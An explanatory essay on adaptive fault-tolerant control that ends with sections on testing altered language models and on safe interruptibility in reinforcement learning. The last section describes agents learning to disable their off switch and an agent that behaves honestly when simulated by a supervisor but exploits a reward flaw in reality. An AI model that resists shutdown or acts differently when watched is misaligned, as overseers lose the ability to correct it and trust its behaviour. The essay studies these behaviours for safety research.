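where Λ is the actuator's remaining effectiveness and d is a constant. For an intact actuator, Λ is 1 and d is 0. The table shows what a faulty aileron would do when the controller commands an angle of 10° and then −10°.

| Fault | Λ | d | Command of 10° | Command of −10° |
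|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the effectiveness lost | 0.5 | 0° | 5° | −5° |
| Bias of 3° | 1 | 3° | 13° | −7° |
| Stuck at 3° | 0 | 3° | 3° | 3° |

*Direct Adaptive Control of Systems with Actuator Failures* (Tao and Joshi, 2008) lists icing and the loss of part of a control surface as causes of reduced effectiveness, and hydraulic failure as a cause of a stuck surface. *Fault tolerant funnel control for uncertain linear systems* (Berger, 2019) also allows for saturation, in which an actuator reaches its limit.

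These faults resemble the ablations that researchers perform on neural networks. Replacing a component's output with zero or its average is like a stuck fault, because the output no longer depends on the input. Reducing the dose of a signal, as in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, is like a loss of effectiveness.

### How the controller adapts

The simplest case has one plant, one actuator and one measured quantity x, such as a rate of roll. Write x′ for the rate at which x changes over time. The plant follows

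x′ = ax + bΛu,

where a describes how x changes without any control, b is the actuator's original strength, and u is now the controller's command. The reference model follows

xm′ = −am·xm + am·r,

where r is the value that the pilot or operator asks for and the positive number am sets how quickly the model reaches it. The controller computes

u = kx·x + kr·r.

The numbers kx and kr are its gains, and adaptation consists of changing them.

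Substituting the controller into the plant gives x′ = (a + bΛkx)x + bΛkr·r. This matches the reference model if the gains have the ideal values

kx* = −(a + am)/(bΛ) and kr* = am/(bΛ).

An engineer who knew Λ could calculate these gains directly. After a fault nobody knows Λ, so the controller has to find suitable gains from the error e = x − xm. If b is positive, it can use the update rules

kx′ = −γ·x·e and kr′ = −γ·r·e,

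where γ sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose x and r are both positive and x is above the reference. Then both gains fall, which reduces the actuator's push and brings x down.

To prove that this works, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can't be negative and never increases as the system runs. Let p = kx − kx* and q = kr − kr* be the distances of the gains from their ideal values. Subtracting the reference model from the plant gives

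e′ = −am·e + bΛ(p·x + q·r).

The Lyapunov function combines the error with these distances:

V = ½e² + (bΛ/2γ)(p² + q²).

The first part of V changes at the rate −am·e² + bΛe(p·x + q·r). Under the update rules, the second part changes at the rate −bΛe(p·x + q·r). The terms that contain p and q cancel, so

V′ = −am·e².

V therefore falls whenever the error e is nonzero. Since V can't fall below zero, the total squared error over all time must be finite. If the command r stays bounded, the error also can't change arbitrarily fast, so it can't keep spiking in ever-briefer bursts. Barbalat's lemma then implies that e goes to zero.

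The update rules don't contain the unknown Λ, which appears only in V, a function used only for the proof. The designer needs to know only that bΛ is positive. *On Adaptive Control with Closed-loop Reference Models* (2013) proves a similar result for a plant in which only the sign of the actuator's effect is known. If the designer got the sign wrong, the terms in p and q would add instead of cancelling, and the updates could make the error worse. *Safe and Stable Adaptive Control for a Class of Dynamic Systems* (Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2023) extends the argument to plants with many measured quantities and several actuators, each with its own unknown effectiveness.

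### A worked example

Let a = 1, b = 2 and am = 2. The ideal gains are then kx* = −1.5/Λ and kr* = 1/Λ. The last column of the table shows where x would settle for a command of r = 1 if the controller kept the ideal gains for an intact actuator.

| Remaining effectiveness Λ | Ideal kx | Ideal kr | Output with the original gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | −3.75 | 2.5 | 4 |
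| 0.25 | −6 | 4 | grows without limit |
| 0 | none | none | grows without limit |

The output rises as the actuator weakens because this plant is unstable. With a = 1, x grows by itself, and most of the actuator's work is holding it back. The original gains keep x bounded as long as Λ is above one third. Larger fixed gains would increase this passive tolerance. With kx = −15 and kr = 14.5, for example, halving the effectiveness moves the output only from 1 to about 1.04, but the controller also reacts ten times as strongly to noise in the measurement of x.

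The adaptive controller brings x back to 1 for any Λ above zero, as long as the commands its gains produce stay within the actuator's limits. At Λ = 0, the command has no effect on the plant, so no choice of gains can restore x.

The output can recover without the gains reaching their ideal values. Suppose x is steady at 1, the command stays at 1, and the effectiveness suddenly halves. Solving the equations shows that the gains settle at about −1.79 and 0.79, whatever the value of γ, rather than at the ideal −3 and 2. The output still returns to 1 because any pair of gains that adds up to −1 and keeps the plant stable holds x at 1. If adaptation stopped there, the plant would respond to a new command only about 40% as fast as the reference model. With adaptation still on, the new command would create a new error and the gains would move again. A command that varies enough eventually drives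 them to the ideal values.

Like Cully and colleagues' robot, the controller compensates whether or not the loss was deliberate. Its update rules depend only on x, r and e, so the loop would also restore the output if an operator had halved the actuator's effectiveness to limit the system. If the operator instead changed the command from 1 to 0.5, the reference model would settle at 0.5 and the loop would hold the plant there.

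### Several actuators

When an actuator fails completely, the others have to take over its work. Wang and Wen (2010) credit Tao, Chen and Joshi, among others, with adaptive controllers from the early 2000s that handle such failures without detecting them. Tao and Joshi set out the conditions in a later overview. With five actuators, of which up to four may fail, there are 31 possible patterns of working and failed actuators. A single controller has to handle all of them without anyone identifying which one has occurred.

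Let the plant follow x′ = Ax + Bu, where x is now a list of measured quantities and each column of the matrix B describes how one actuator pushes on them. Let σ be a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each failed actuator and zeros elsewhere, and let I be the identity matrix. The redundancy condition is

rank[B(I − σ)] = rank[B]

for every pattern of failures the controller should survive. The rank counts the independent directions in which the actuators can push the plant. The condition therefore requires that the working actuators can still push in every direction that the full set could. Berger describes a similar requirement in terms of groups of actuators that perform the same task, with at least one in each group still partly working.

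The matching condition requires that, for each pattern of failures, some set of gains would make the plant behave exactly like the reference model. The designer doesn't need to know these gains. If both conditions hold, along with a condition on signs like the one in the simple case, then by Tao and Joshi's theorem every signal stays bounded and the error goes to zero. Each new failure changes the ideal gains and can make the Lyapunov function jump, but it falls again afterwards.

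These conditions are demanding. A plant with three actuators can survive the loss of any two only if all three push it along the same line, as three motors on one shaft would. Tao and Joshi acknowledge that matching may be difficult in a real aircraft, whose dynamics are uncertain and change during flight. The conditions are weaker if the controller only has to make a few chosen outputs follow their targets, rather than everything it measures.

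In *Fault-Tolerant Flight Control Using One Aerodynamic Control Surface*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2019) tested a small unmanned aircraft with little redundancy. It had a propeller and only two control surfaces, each of which affected both pitch and roll. When one surface stuck, the other could not control both independently. The researchers used the working surface to control roll, because the aircraft had to turn to reach a landing site, and relied on the aircraft's natural stability to keep the pitch angle acceptable. In flight tests the aircraft followed its route and made its final approach by itself. The controller switched to a design prepared in advance rather than adapting, and the researchers had to signal to it that a surface had stuck.

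### The internal model principle

A stuck actuator can also leave a constant push that the others have to cancel. Suppose two actuators share the work in the earlier example, so that x′ = x + u₁ + u₂, and both receive the same command. If the second sticks at 0.4, doubling the gains to −3 and 2 gives

x′ = −2x + 2r + 0.4.

The output then settles 0.2 above the command. To remove this offset, Tao and Joshi add a further term θ to the command. In the simple case, its update rule is

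θ′ = −γe.

θ keeps falling while x is too high. Once θ reaches −0.4, the error is zero, so θ stays there and continues to cancel the push. Engineers call a unit like this an integrator because it adds up the error over time.

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle. It applies to a controller that has to keep the error at zero despite a persistent disturbance, even if the plant's properties change slightly. Such a controller must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of whatever process could generate the disturbance. For example, it needs something that can hold a constant value, such as an integrator, to cancel a constant push, and an oscillator with the same frequency to cancel a steady vibration.

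The "model" in the internal model principle can be very small. The integrator can hold a value when the error is zero, but it contains no description of an actuator, a fault or an aircraft. Francis and Wonham's main theorem concerns perfect cancellation in linear systems, so it doesn't rule out approximate compensation without an internal model. In the worked example, high fixed gains without an integrator left an error of only 4%.

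### Evidence from flight tests

Shore and Bodson, in *Flight testing of a reconfigurable control system on an unmanned aircraft*, tested whether a control system could compensate for a frozen aileron on a twin-engine balsa-wood model aircraft. A pilot flew it by radio, and a computer on the ground modified the pilot's commands 96 times a second. The researchers created the fault by holding the left aileron in its neutral position while the right one continued to work.

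The computer estimated how strongly the ailerons made the aircraft roll, giving recent measurements more weight than old ones. It then multiplied the pilot's roll command by the desired effectiveness, 6.0, divided by the estimated effectiveness. Earlier flights with both ailerons working had given an estimate of about 6.6, which would multiply the command by 0.91. When one aileron was frozen, the estimate was about half as large, so the multiplier would be about 1.8.

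The estimate took three to nine seconds to converge after an aileron fault. In the test with compensation, the response to the pilot's commands returned close to the desired value, though it deviated temporarily when the fault began and ended. The pilot reported that the aircraft responded more consistently. The researchers limited the compensation so that the computer could multiply a command by at most three.

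Shore and Bodson describe their method as a special case of control with a reference model. It is indirect by the definition in Safe AI Lab's *Introduction to Adaptive Control* (2020), because it estimates the plant's properties and calculates the controller's settings from them. The derivation above uses direct adaptive control, which adjusts the gains from the error without estimating Λ. The flight shows that adaptation can make up for a lost aileron outside simulation, but it doesn't test the update rules in the proof.

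It was also a fairly easy case, because the aircraft was very stable and an aileron frozen at neutral doesn't produce a constant roll. The researchers tested one in another flight by setting the right engine to idle. This would have rolled the aircraft at about 18 degrees per second, but the computer estimated the roll and removed much of it. In an earlier test with a failed engine and no compensation, the aircraft had crashed.

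The estimates were reliable only for controls that the pilot used often, because estimation requires commands that vary enough. On one flight, the pilot used the rudder only once, and the estimate of its effectiveness barely changed until that moment, when it jumped.

Lee, Spencer and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Flight Testing of a Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Autopilot for Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, tested the harder case of an aileron stuck at an unknown angle, but only in simulation. Their adaptive autopilot restored the aircraft's ability to follow its planned path about as closely as an intact aircraft. In physical flights, they weakened the autopilot itself by scaling down its fixed gains. In simulation, the adaptive gains grew as the researchers reduced the fixed ones, and the adaptive part could learn to fly the aircraft even with the fixed gains at zero. Reducing the fixed gains is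 closer to ablating part of a neural network than jamming an aileron is, because the fixed gains are part of the controller.

An adaptive controller can contain a neural network. In *Flight test results of adaptive controllers in presence of severe structural damage*, Chowdhary, Johnson and colleagues describe flying an aircraft with a quarter of its left wing missing. Their controller used a reference model, with a neural network as the adaptive element. A network can therefore take part in active fault tolerance if it keeps learning during operation.

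### How far the comparison with neural networks goes

Self-repair happens with fixed weights, so it is closer to passive tolerance, while retraining is closer to active adaptation.

| | Adaptive controller | Network during training | Network with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for correct behaviour | Reference model | Training data or rewards | None that it is compared with |
| Error signal | Plant minus reference model | Loss | None |
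| What changes after a loss | Gains | Weights | Activations only |
| Guarantee of recovery | Yes, under the conditions above | None in general | None |

The resemblance between training and adaptation is partly mathematical. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, give an update known as the MIT rule, which changes a controller setting θ at the rate

θ′ = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ.

The MIT rule is gradient descent on the loss ½e², the same kind of step that trains a neural network. The network's weights also add up past updates and keep their values when the gradient is zero, much as an integrator does. But the proof of recovery depends on the update rules derived from the Lyapunov function, and neither the MIT rule nor language model training has such a general guarantee.

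The matching condition also limits the comparison, because it is the engineer's assumption that suitable gains exist after the fault. Nobody can check in advance whether a damaged language model has weights that would restore a function, or whether gradient descent would find them. Researchers can only find out case by case, by retraining, and DistilBERT recovered much more fully than the larger pruned models did.

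The error signals also differ. An adaptive controller measures the output that the fault disturbs, so when an actuator fails, the resulting error drives the controller to compensate. In benign relearning, the training data don't contain the removed knowledge, so the control theorems give no reason to expect that knowledge to return. Fine-tuning on the removed material is a closer parallel to adaptive control, because every missing answer adds to the training loss.

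Self-repair fits the passive category less neatly than the table suggests, because a fixed controller with feedback measures the plant's output and corrects for it. Within a single forward pass, later components respond to the residual stream, but none receives the difference between the final answer and the correct one, so they act more like a fixed spring than a controller.

A language model that works in many steps gets some feedback because it can read the results of its earlier actions in its context. If a tool fails, the model may try another without any change to its weights. The user's request then partly serves as a reference model. But the adjustment lasts only as long as the context, whereas an adaptive controller keeps its adjusted gains.

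## Where compensation fails and how it hides damage

The proof that an adaptive controller recovers from a weakened actuator assumes that the actuator can push as hard as the controller commands, that the sensors work, and that the equations describe the whole plant. Real machines often violate these assumptions. When one fails, the controller may recover only partly or make the damage worse. Even a full recovery uses up some of the system's margin, which someone watching only the output can't see.

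### Actuators at their limits

The plant in the earlier worked example follows x′ = x + 2Λu, where Λ is the actuator's remaining effectiveness and u is the controller's command. Holding x at 1 requires x′ = 0, so the command must be

u = −1/(2Λ).

Suppose the actuator saturates at 2, meaning that commands beyond 2 or −2 have no further effect.

| Remaining effectiveness Λ | Command needed to hold x at 1 | Share of the limit |
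|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | −2 | 100% |
| 0.2 | −2.5 | 125% |

Recovery fails once Λ is below 0.25. The controller still measures an error and keeps changing its gains, but the actuator is already at its maximum output.

Because this plant is unstable, the controller can lose control of it even when Λ is above 0.25. The strongest downward push is 4Λ, so if x exceeds 4Λ, it keeps growing whatever the controller does. An intact actuator can bring x back from anything below 4, but at Λ = 0.3 only from below 1.2. If Λ suddenly drops to 0.3 while x is 1, and the controller keeps its original gains, x passes 1.2 after about 0.28 units of time. After that, adaptation can't bring x back, even though suitable gains exist.

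Stengel describes the same problem in general terms. After a failure, the remaining actuators may have to work harder, which can shrink the range of states from which an unstable plant can recover. Stengel also doubts that a controller can learn about a new kind of failure and respond to it properly at the same time, and so expects designers to prepare most responses in advance.

If an actuator fails completely, sending it larger commands has no effect. Recovery then depends on whether another actuator can push in the same direction, which is the redundancy condition from Tao and Joshi's theorem.

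### Losses that produce no error

A controller can respond only to what its sensors measure. Zhang (2017), in *Fault Tolerant Control of Automotive Air Conditioning Systems using a GIMC Structure*, simulated a car's air conditioner whose controller adjusts a compressor to keep the refrigerant at a chosen pressure. When Zhang added a false 5 kPa to the pressure reading, a fixed controller sped up the compressor by 50 rpm, which kept the reading normal but left the true pressure 5 kPa too low. A second controller, which estimated the fault and allowed for it, sped up the compressor by only 10 rpm and left the true pressure about 1 kPa off.

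Stengel gives another example, in which two identical controllers run in parallel and the plant receives the average of their outputs. Suppose both outputs start at 1, then one drifts up to 3 and the other down to −1. The average is still 1, so the plant behaves normally and the drift does not affect the error. If the controllers contain integrators, nothing brings the outputs back together. The gap can grow until the monitoring system disconnects a controller that still works.

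### Commands that vary too little

When the effectiveness halved in the worked example, the gains settled at about −1.79 and 0.79 instead of the ideal −3 and 2, leaving gaps of p = 1.21 and q = −1.21. These gaps affect the plant only through the sum p·x + q·r, where r is the value the operator asks for. With x and r both at 1, the gaps cancel, so there is no error to drive further learning.

To make the gains converge to their ideal values, engineers require persistent excitation. This means that there is a window length T and a positive number α such that, over every window of that length,

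∫ (p·x + q·r)² dt ≥ α(p² + q²)

for all p and q. No combination of wrong gains can then go unnoticed for long. When x and r stay at 1, the left side is zero whenever q = −p, so the condition fails. If the operator changes r to 2, the sum immediately becomes 1.21 − 2.42 = −1.21, and an error appears.

Fault detectors that learn from data have a similar problem. Stengel points out that a neural network meant to detect failures would learn little from monitoring a plant that works normally.

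### Actuators that work against the controller

An actuator can also keep its full strength but stop following commands. In 2021, a software failure made the Nauka module's thrusters misfire after it docked with the International Space Station. The station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes, and other thrusters had to counteract Nauka's until the module ran out of fuel. *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (2020) notes that research on fault tolerance had covered actuators that lock in place or weaken, but not ones that act at full strength without control.

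Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, work out when a system can survive this. They write the plant as

x′ = Ax + Bu + Cw,

where u contains the commands to the working actuators and w is whatever the others do. Every entry of u and w lies between −1 and 1. The system is resilient if, for every possible w and every target, some u brings x to the target. The controller can't foresee w, but it can react immediately, because Bouvier and Ornik assume a sensor on every actuator.

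Their method sets aside enough control to cancel the worst possible w, then examines what remains. Suppose x is a single quantity, the working actuators can push with a strength of up to 3, and the lost one with up to 1. Cancelling the lost actuator leaves 2, so the damaged system can reach the same targets as an ordinary one whose actuators have strength 2. If the lost actuator could push with a strength of 4, the others could not cancel it.

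Bouvier and Ornik prove exactly when a damaged system can return to its resting state from any starting point. Since the actuator limits are equal in both directions, their conditions reduce to two. First, the remaining pushes, combined with the plant's own motion, must be able to affect every direction of x. Second, no eigenvalue of A may have a positive real part, because such an eigenvalue would make part of the motion grow exponentially on its own. The unstable worked example fails the second condition, which is consistent with its limited range of recovery under saturation.

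Reaching every target is harder. It requires the eigenvalues to have real parts of exactly zero, because a plant that naturally settles pulls back more strongly the further the target is from rest. Bouvier and Ornik acknowledge that most systems don't meet this condition, so they also calculate which nearby targets can still be reached.

The theory was applied to a model of a fighter jet. The jet's thrust vectoring, which steers by deflecting the engine exhaust, affects pitch and yaw more than all the other actuators combined, so they can't cancel its effect. For any other single actuator, the remaining ones can. After losing control of one wing flap, the model could still reach roll rates of up to 1.2 radians per second in either direction within 0.2 seconds.

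Their other example is an office where a worker stays late and overrides the temperature controller by opening and closing a door and a window. The building can still reach its target temperature, but it may take 2.6 times as long from the starting temperatures they chose. If the worker instead takes over the central heating and air conditioning, it may take 4.7 times as long. In the equations, a deliberate override is the same as a malfunction, and the controller works to cancel it.

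The theorems show whether suitable commands exist, but not whether an adaptive controller would find them. Bouvier and Ornik expect adaptive control to perform poorly here, because the lost actuator's behaviour may change faster than the controller can estimate it. Their proof applies only to linear systems, but *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) extends the theory to nonlinear ones.

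### When adaptation makes a system unstable

Adaptation can itself destabilise a plant that a fixed controller would handle safely. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, demonstrated this with an example that engineers now call Rohrs's counterexample. The plant is

x′ = −x + 2v,

where v is the push that the actuator delivers. The designer assumes that v equals the command u, but v actually follows u with a short lag. Engineers call such effects unmodelled dynamics, and every physical system has some. In this example, the lag is harmless for moderate fixed gains. The loop becomes unstable only when the feedback gain kx passes about −17, and it starts at −0.65.

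Rohrs and colleagues first used the command 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t). At that frequency, the loop's response arrives half a cycle late, so corrections that should oppose an oscillation reinforce it. The oscillation and the gains grew until the system became unstable. The system stayed stable when the command's oscillation was slightly larger but had about half the frequency.

A disturbance can have the same result without any oscillation. In another simulation, the command was zero and a constant 3 was added to the measured output y. The error then equals y, and the update rule from the earlier derivation becomes

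kx′ = −γy².

A square can't be negative, so the gain can only fall. According to the equations, the measured output for a slowly changing gain is about 3/(1 − 2kx). This falls from 1.3 at the starting gain to less than 0.1 at a gain of −17, so the output looks better and better until the loop becomes unstable. Rohrs and colleagues found that the drift occurs however small the disturbance is, although halving the disturbance makes the drift take four times as long. They concluded that engineers could not use the adaptive algorithms of the time with confidence.

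Engineers responded by restricting adaptation. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain the drift as wind-up, in which the controller keeps accumulating an error it can't remove, and describe corrections that keep the gains bounded. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested a cap of 16.7 on the size of the gain in Rohrs's example. With the 16.1 command, the gain drifted for about 1,377 seconds before nearing the cap, but the system remained bounded. Without the cap, the system became unstable.

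Hussain and colleagues prove that the signals stay bounded, but not that the plant follows its reference. With a constant command of 10, the gain kept moving into and out of the region near the cap. A cap also limits how much damage the controller can compensate for. In the worked example, a controller with a cap of 6 could not match the reference model if Λ fell below 0.25. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) adds that with unmodelled dynamics and limits on the inputs, the guarantees no longer hold from every starting state.

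An adaptive controller contributed to the crash that killed the US pilot Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. He was flying an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft. According to The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017), an electrical disturbance during the climb made the aircraft harder to control, and it drifted off its heading and went into a spin. Adams recovered from the spin but was left upside down and diving at Mach 4.7. As the air grew thicker, the adaptive controller made the aircraft oscillate in pitch until aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

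The controller was only one of several causes of the accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the start of the accident to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment and says the control system contributed. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a reanalysis by Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), found that electrical, flight-control and instrument failures affected both the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions. The accident is therefore good evidence that adaptation can add to existing damage, but weaker evidence that adaptation alone would have destroyed the aircraft.

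### Fault masking

Compensation that keeps the output normal hides the fault from anyone who monitors only the output. Engineers call this fault masking. In another of Zhang's simulations, a fault made the compressor run 40 rpm faster than the controller commanded. The controller with fault compensation lowered its command by 40 rpm, and the pressure returned to its target after a brief disturbance. The fixed controller lowered its command by only 20 rpm.

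The fault was still visible in the control effort, or how hard the controller has to work. In the worked example, x stays at 1 when Λ falls from 1 to 0.25, but the command changes from −0.5 to −2. An engineer who knows the plant can calculate Λ from the command. Someone who monitors only x sees nothing wrong until the actuator reaches its limit, after which the controller can't compensate for any further loss.

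Control effort is informative only if the engineer knows what it should be. Zhang's fault detector used a model of the air conditioner to compare the commands with the measured outputs. Under steady conditions, it could tell the compressor fault from the sensor fault, but it also reacted to changes in the outside air. Zhang had to add a temperature sensor inside the system to make the detector reliable.

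### Active diagnosis

Engineers can't detect a weakened actuator from control effort when the system needs no control. If x and r are both zero in the worked example, the command is zero for every value of Λ. In active diagnosis, an engineer can expose the fault by adding a known test signal and measuring the response. Adding 0.1 to the command makes x start to rise at a rate of 0.2 if the actuator is intact, but only 0.1 if it has lost half its effectiveness.

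The engineer has to measure this response before the controller cancels it, or include the cancelling command in the calculation. The signal must be large enough to stand out from noise but small enough not to disturb the plant. It must also avoid frequencies that destabilize the system, as the 16.1 rad/s command did in Rohrs's example. A well-chosen signal can supply the variation that persistent excitation requires, so the same test can reveal a fault and help the controller adapt to it.

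### Testing an altered model

The control theorems don't cover language models, so these ideas apply to them only by analogy. Testing a model's answers is like monitoring x. The score can stay high immediately after an ablation because other components compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2. The direct effects of the remaining components correspond to control effort, and a developer can measure how they change after an intervention.

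Other experiments apply something like a test signal. Conditional co-ablation removes a further head while the primary ones are missing. Deeb and Roger's test for hidden knowledge retrains the model on some of the unlearned facts and measures the response by its score on the others.

Testing a model's answers also can't show how it will behave after more training, because the weights stay fixed during the test. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the result depends on the data, much as what an adaptive controller learns depends on the commands it receives. A model that still lacks a dangerous skill after fine-tuning on customer-service conversations might regain it from programming exercises. Developers should therefore run retraining tests with several kinds of data, including the kinds customers are likely to use.

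Internal measurements become less reliable once training acts on them. Zhang's fixed controller kept the faulty pressure reading normal because it controlled that reading. Similarly, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 features linked to misalignment, the misalignment returned through other features. A monitor that measured only the original 20 could have missed it. A developer who uses an internal measurement as a training target therefore needs a separate one for testing.

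The analogy is weakest where engineers use a model of the plant to calculate how much effort a healthy system should need, because nobody has a comparable prediction for a language model's attention heads. Fine-tuning also changes activations for harmless reasons, just as changes in the outside air affected Zhang's detector. A developer can partly allow for this by giving an unaltered copy of the model the same fine-tuning and looking for internal changes that occur only in the altered one.

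## Learning rules that adapt to being overridden, and rules that do not

Adaptive controllers counteract an override as they would a fault, because both produce an error. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, some learning rules also adapt to an operator who overrides the program's actions, but others learn as if the operator weren't there.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards. A discount γ usually makes later rewards count for less, so a reward arriving after n steps counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one.

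*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which its designers consider more important. But it rains half the time, and then an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. The robot may therefore learn to stay inside. An agent that could reach its off switch might learn to disable it for the same reason.

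Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, for example with one that stops all movement, rather than as an event in the environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if its policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such an agent does not learn to avoid or seek interruption.

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, describe problems with two simpler remedies. Switching off learning during an interruption doesn't help if the shortened trial still earns less in total. Compensating the agent too little for lost reward leaves it better off disabling the button, while compensating it too much could encourage it to interrupt itself. They instead propose connecting the interrupted agent to a simulation where it continues to earn rewards.

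### Where the override enters the calculation

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, it moves this estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all possible next actions a′. Another method, Sarsa, uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next. If an operator overrides that next action, the override affects Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's.

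Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update always takes the next action, a′, from the agent's own policy, even when the operator has made the agent take a different action.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to a much wider range of overrides. The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, specifies the states, actions, rewards, discount and probability of each next state. Their modified-action version adds a function

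P_A(a | π, s),

which is the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without an override, this is simply the policy's own probability for a. A stop button, a ban on some actions or a worn motor changes P_A and leaves everything else the same. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other situations.

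| Objective | Example | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise total reward | Evolution strategies | Adapts to them |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Value of the agent's own policy | Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them |
| Value of the executed actions | Empirical Sarsa | Adapts to later ones but ignores the current one |

Evolution strategies try out variations of a policy and favour those that earn more. Anything that changes the total reward, including an override, therefore affects which policy they find. Q-learning instead looks for estimates that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

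Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward and E is the average over possible next states. P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the same with or without an override.

Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's policy, much like Orseau and Armstrong's safe version of Sarsa, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent executed. The equations for Empirical Sarsa don't always have a solution, and when they don't, it has no policy to settle on.

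How a method responds to being overridden depends on whether the override enters the quantity that the method estimates or maximises. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) linked differences in response to whether a method is on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy method, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy it is following, whereas an off-policy method, such as Q-learning, can learn the best policy while following another. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides, and Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, which are also on-policy, can learn different behaviour from each other.

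### A choice between two routes

Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 1 by a two-step route or a four-step route, and the discount factor is 0.9. An operator stops the robot halfway along the short route half the time, and it then earns nothing. The operator never stops it on the long route.

| | Two-step route | Four-step route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the override | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 | Short |
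| Counting the override | 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405 | 0.656 | Long |

At the halfway point, moving forward is worth 0.9 and stopping is worth zero. Q-learning uses the larger number, so it values the short route at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same value once the robot's policy is to move forward. Empirical Sarsa averages over what the robot actually does and gets 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.405. Evolution strategies compare the average returns, 0.405 for the short route and 0.656 for the long one, and also favour the long route.

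When the override is counted, the long route is better if the operator stops the robot more than 19% of the time. If the operator instead stopped the robot at the start of the short route, Empirical Sarsa would choose that route, because it ignores overrides of the current action and so would value the first step as if the robot had carried it out.

Because it ignores the override, the Q-learning robot earns 0.405 on average, 38% less than it would by taking the long route. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes the more general point that an agent usually does worse if it disregards how a human may override its decisions. In control terms, Q-learning's error signal is the gap between its estimate and its target, and that gap doesn't reflect the lost reward.

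### Testing the rules

Langlois and Everitt tested all four methods in an environment where a supervisor checks the agent's behaviour by simulating it. The agent first chooses whether to do a task for real or in simulation, and 10% of the time it gets the other option. In simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earns 2 for completing the task and 3 for exploiting the flaw. Whenever the agent reaches the real task, the supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

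Each method learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The last column gives the average reward implied by these rules.

| Method | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

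Completing the task honestly in both simulation and reality would have earned a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by producing an agent that behaved well in simulation but, in reality, exploited the flaw in the reward. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the safest because their agents make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

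They also used two small grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first detours to disable its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its later actions become random, which makes the goal harder to reach.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the off switch but avoided the whisky. Both the supervisor and the whisky change which actions the agent executes, so a method that ignores one also ignores the other. An agent that doesn't learn to resist a supervisor may therefore fail to protect itself from damage. If a motor jammed half the time on the robot's short route, the numbers would be the same as with the operator, and Q-learning would still take that route.

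### Which action gets the credit

Q-learning ignores an override only if the training data record the action that the agent actually executed. Suppose the operator stops the robot halfway along the short route, but the data record a move forward. Q-learning then treats the override as part of the environment's dynamics. It estimates that moving forward is worth 0.45 instead of 0.9 and that the short route is worth 0.405, so it chooses the long route.

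Leike and colleagues encountered this with Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Rainbow didn't learn to disable the off switch, but they had to change the program so that it learned from the action that was executed rather than the one the agent had proposed.

Designers could use this by recording the executed action when a supervisor intervenes and the intended action when the agent is damaged. Q-learning would then learn to avoid damage without adapting to the supervisor's interventions. Langlois and Everitt note that this doesn't work for some overrides, such as those that depend on how the policy would behave in other states.

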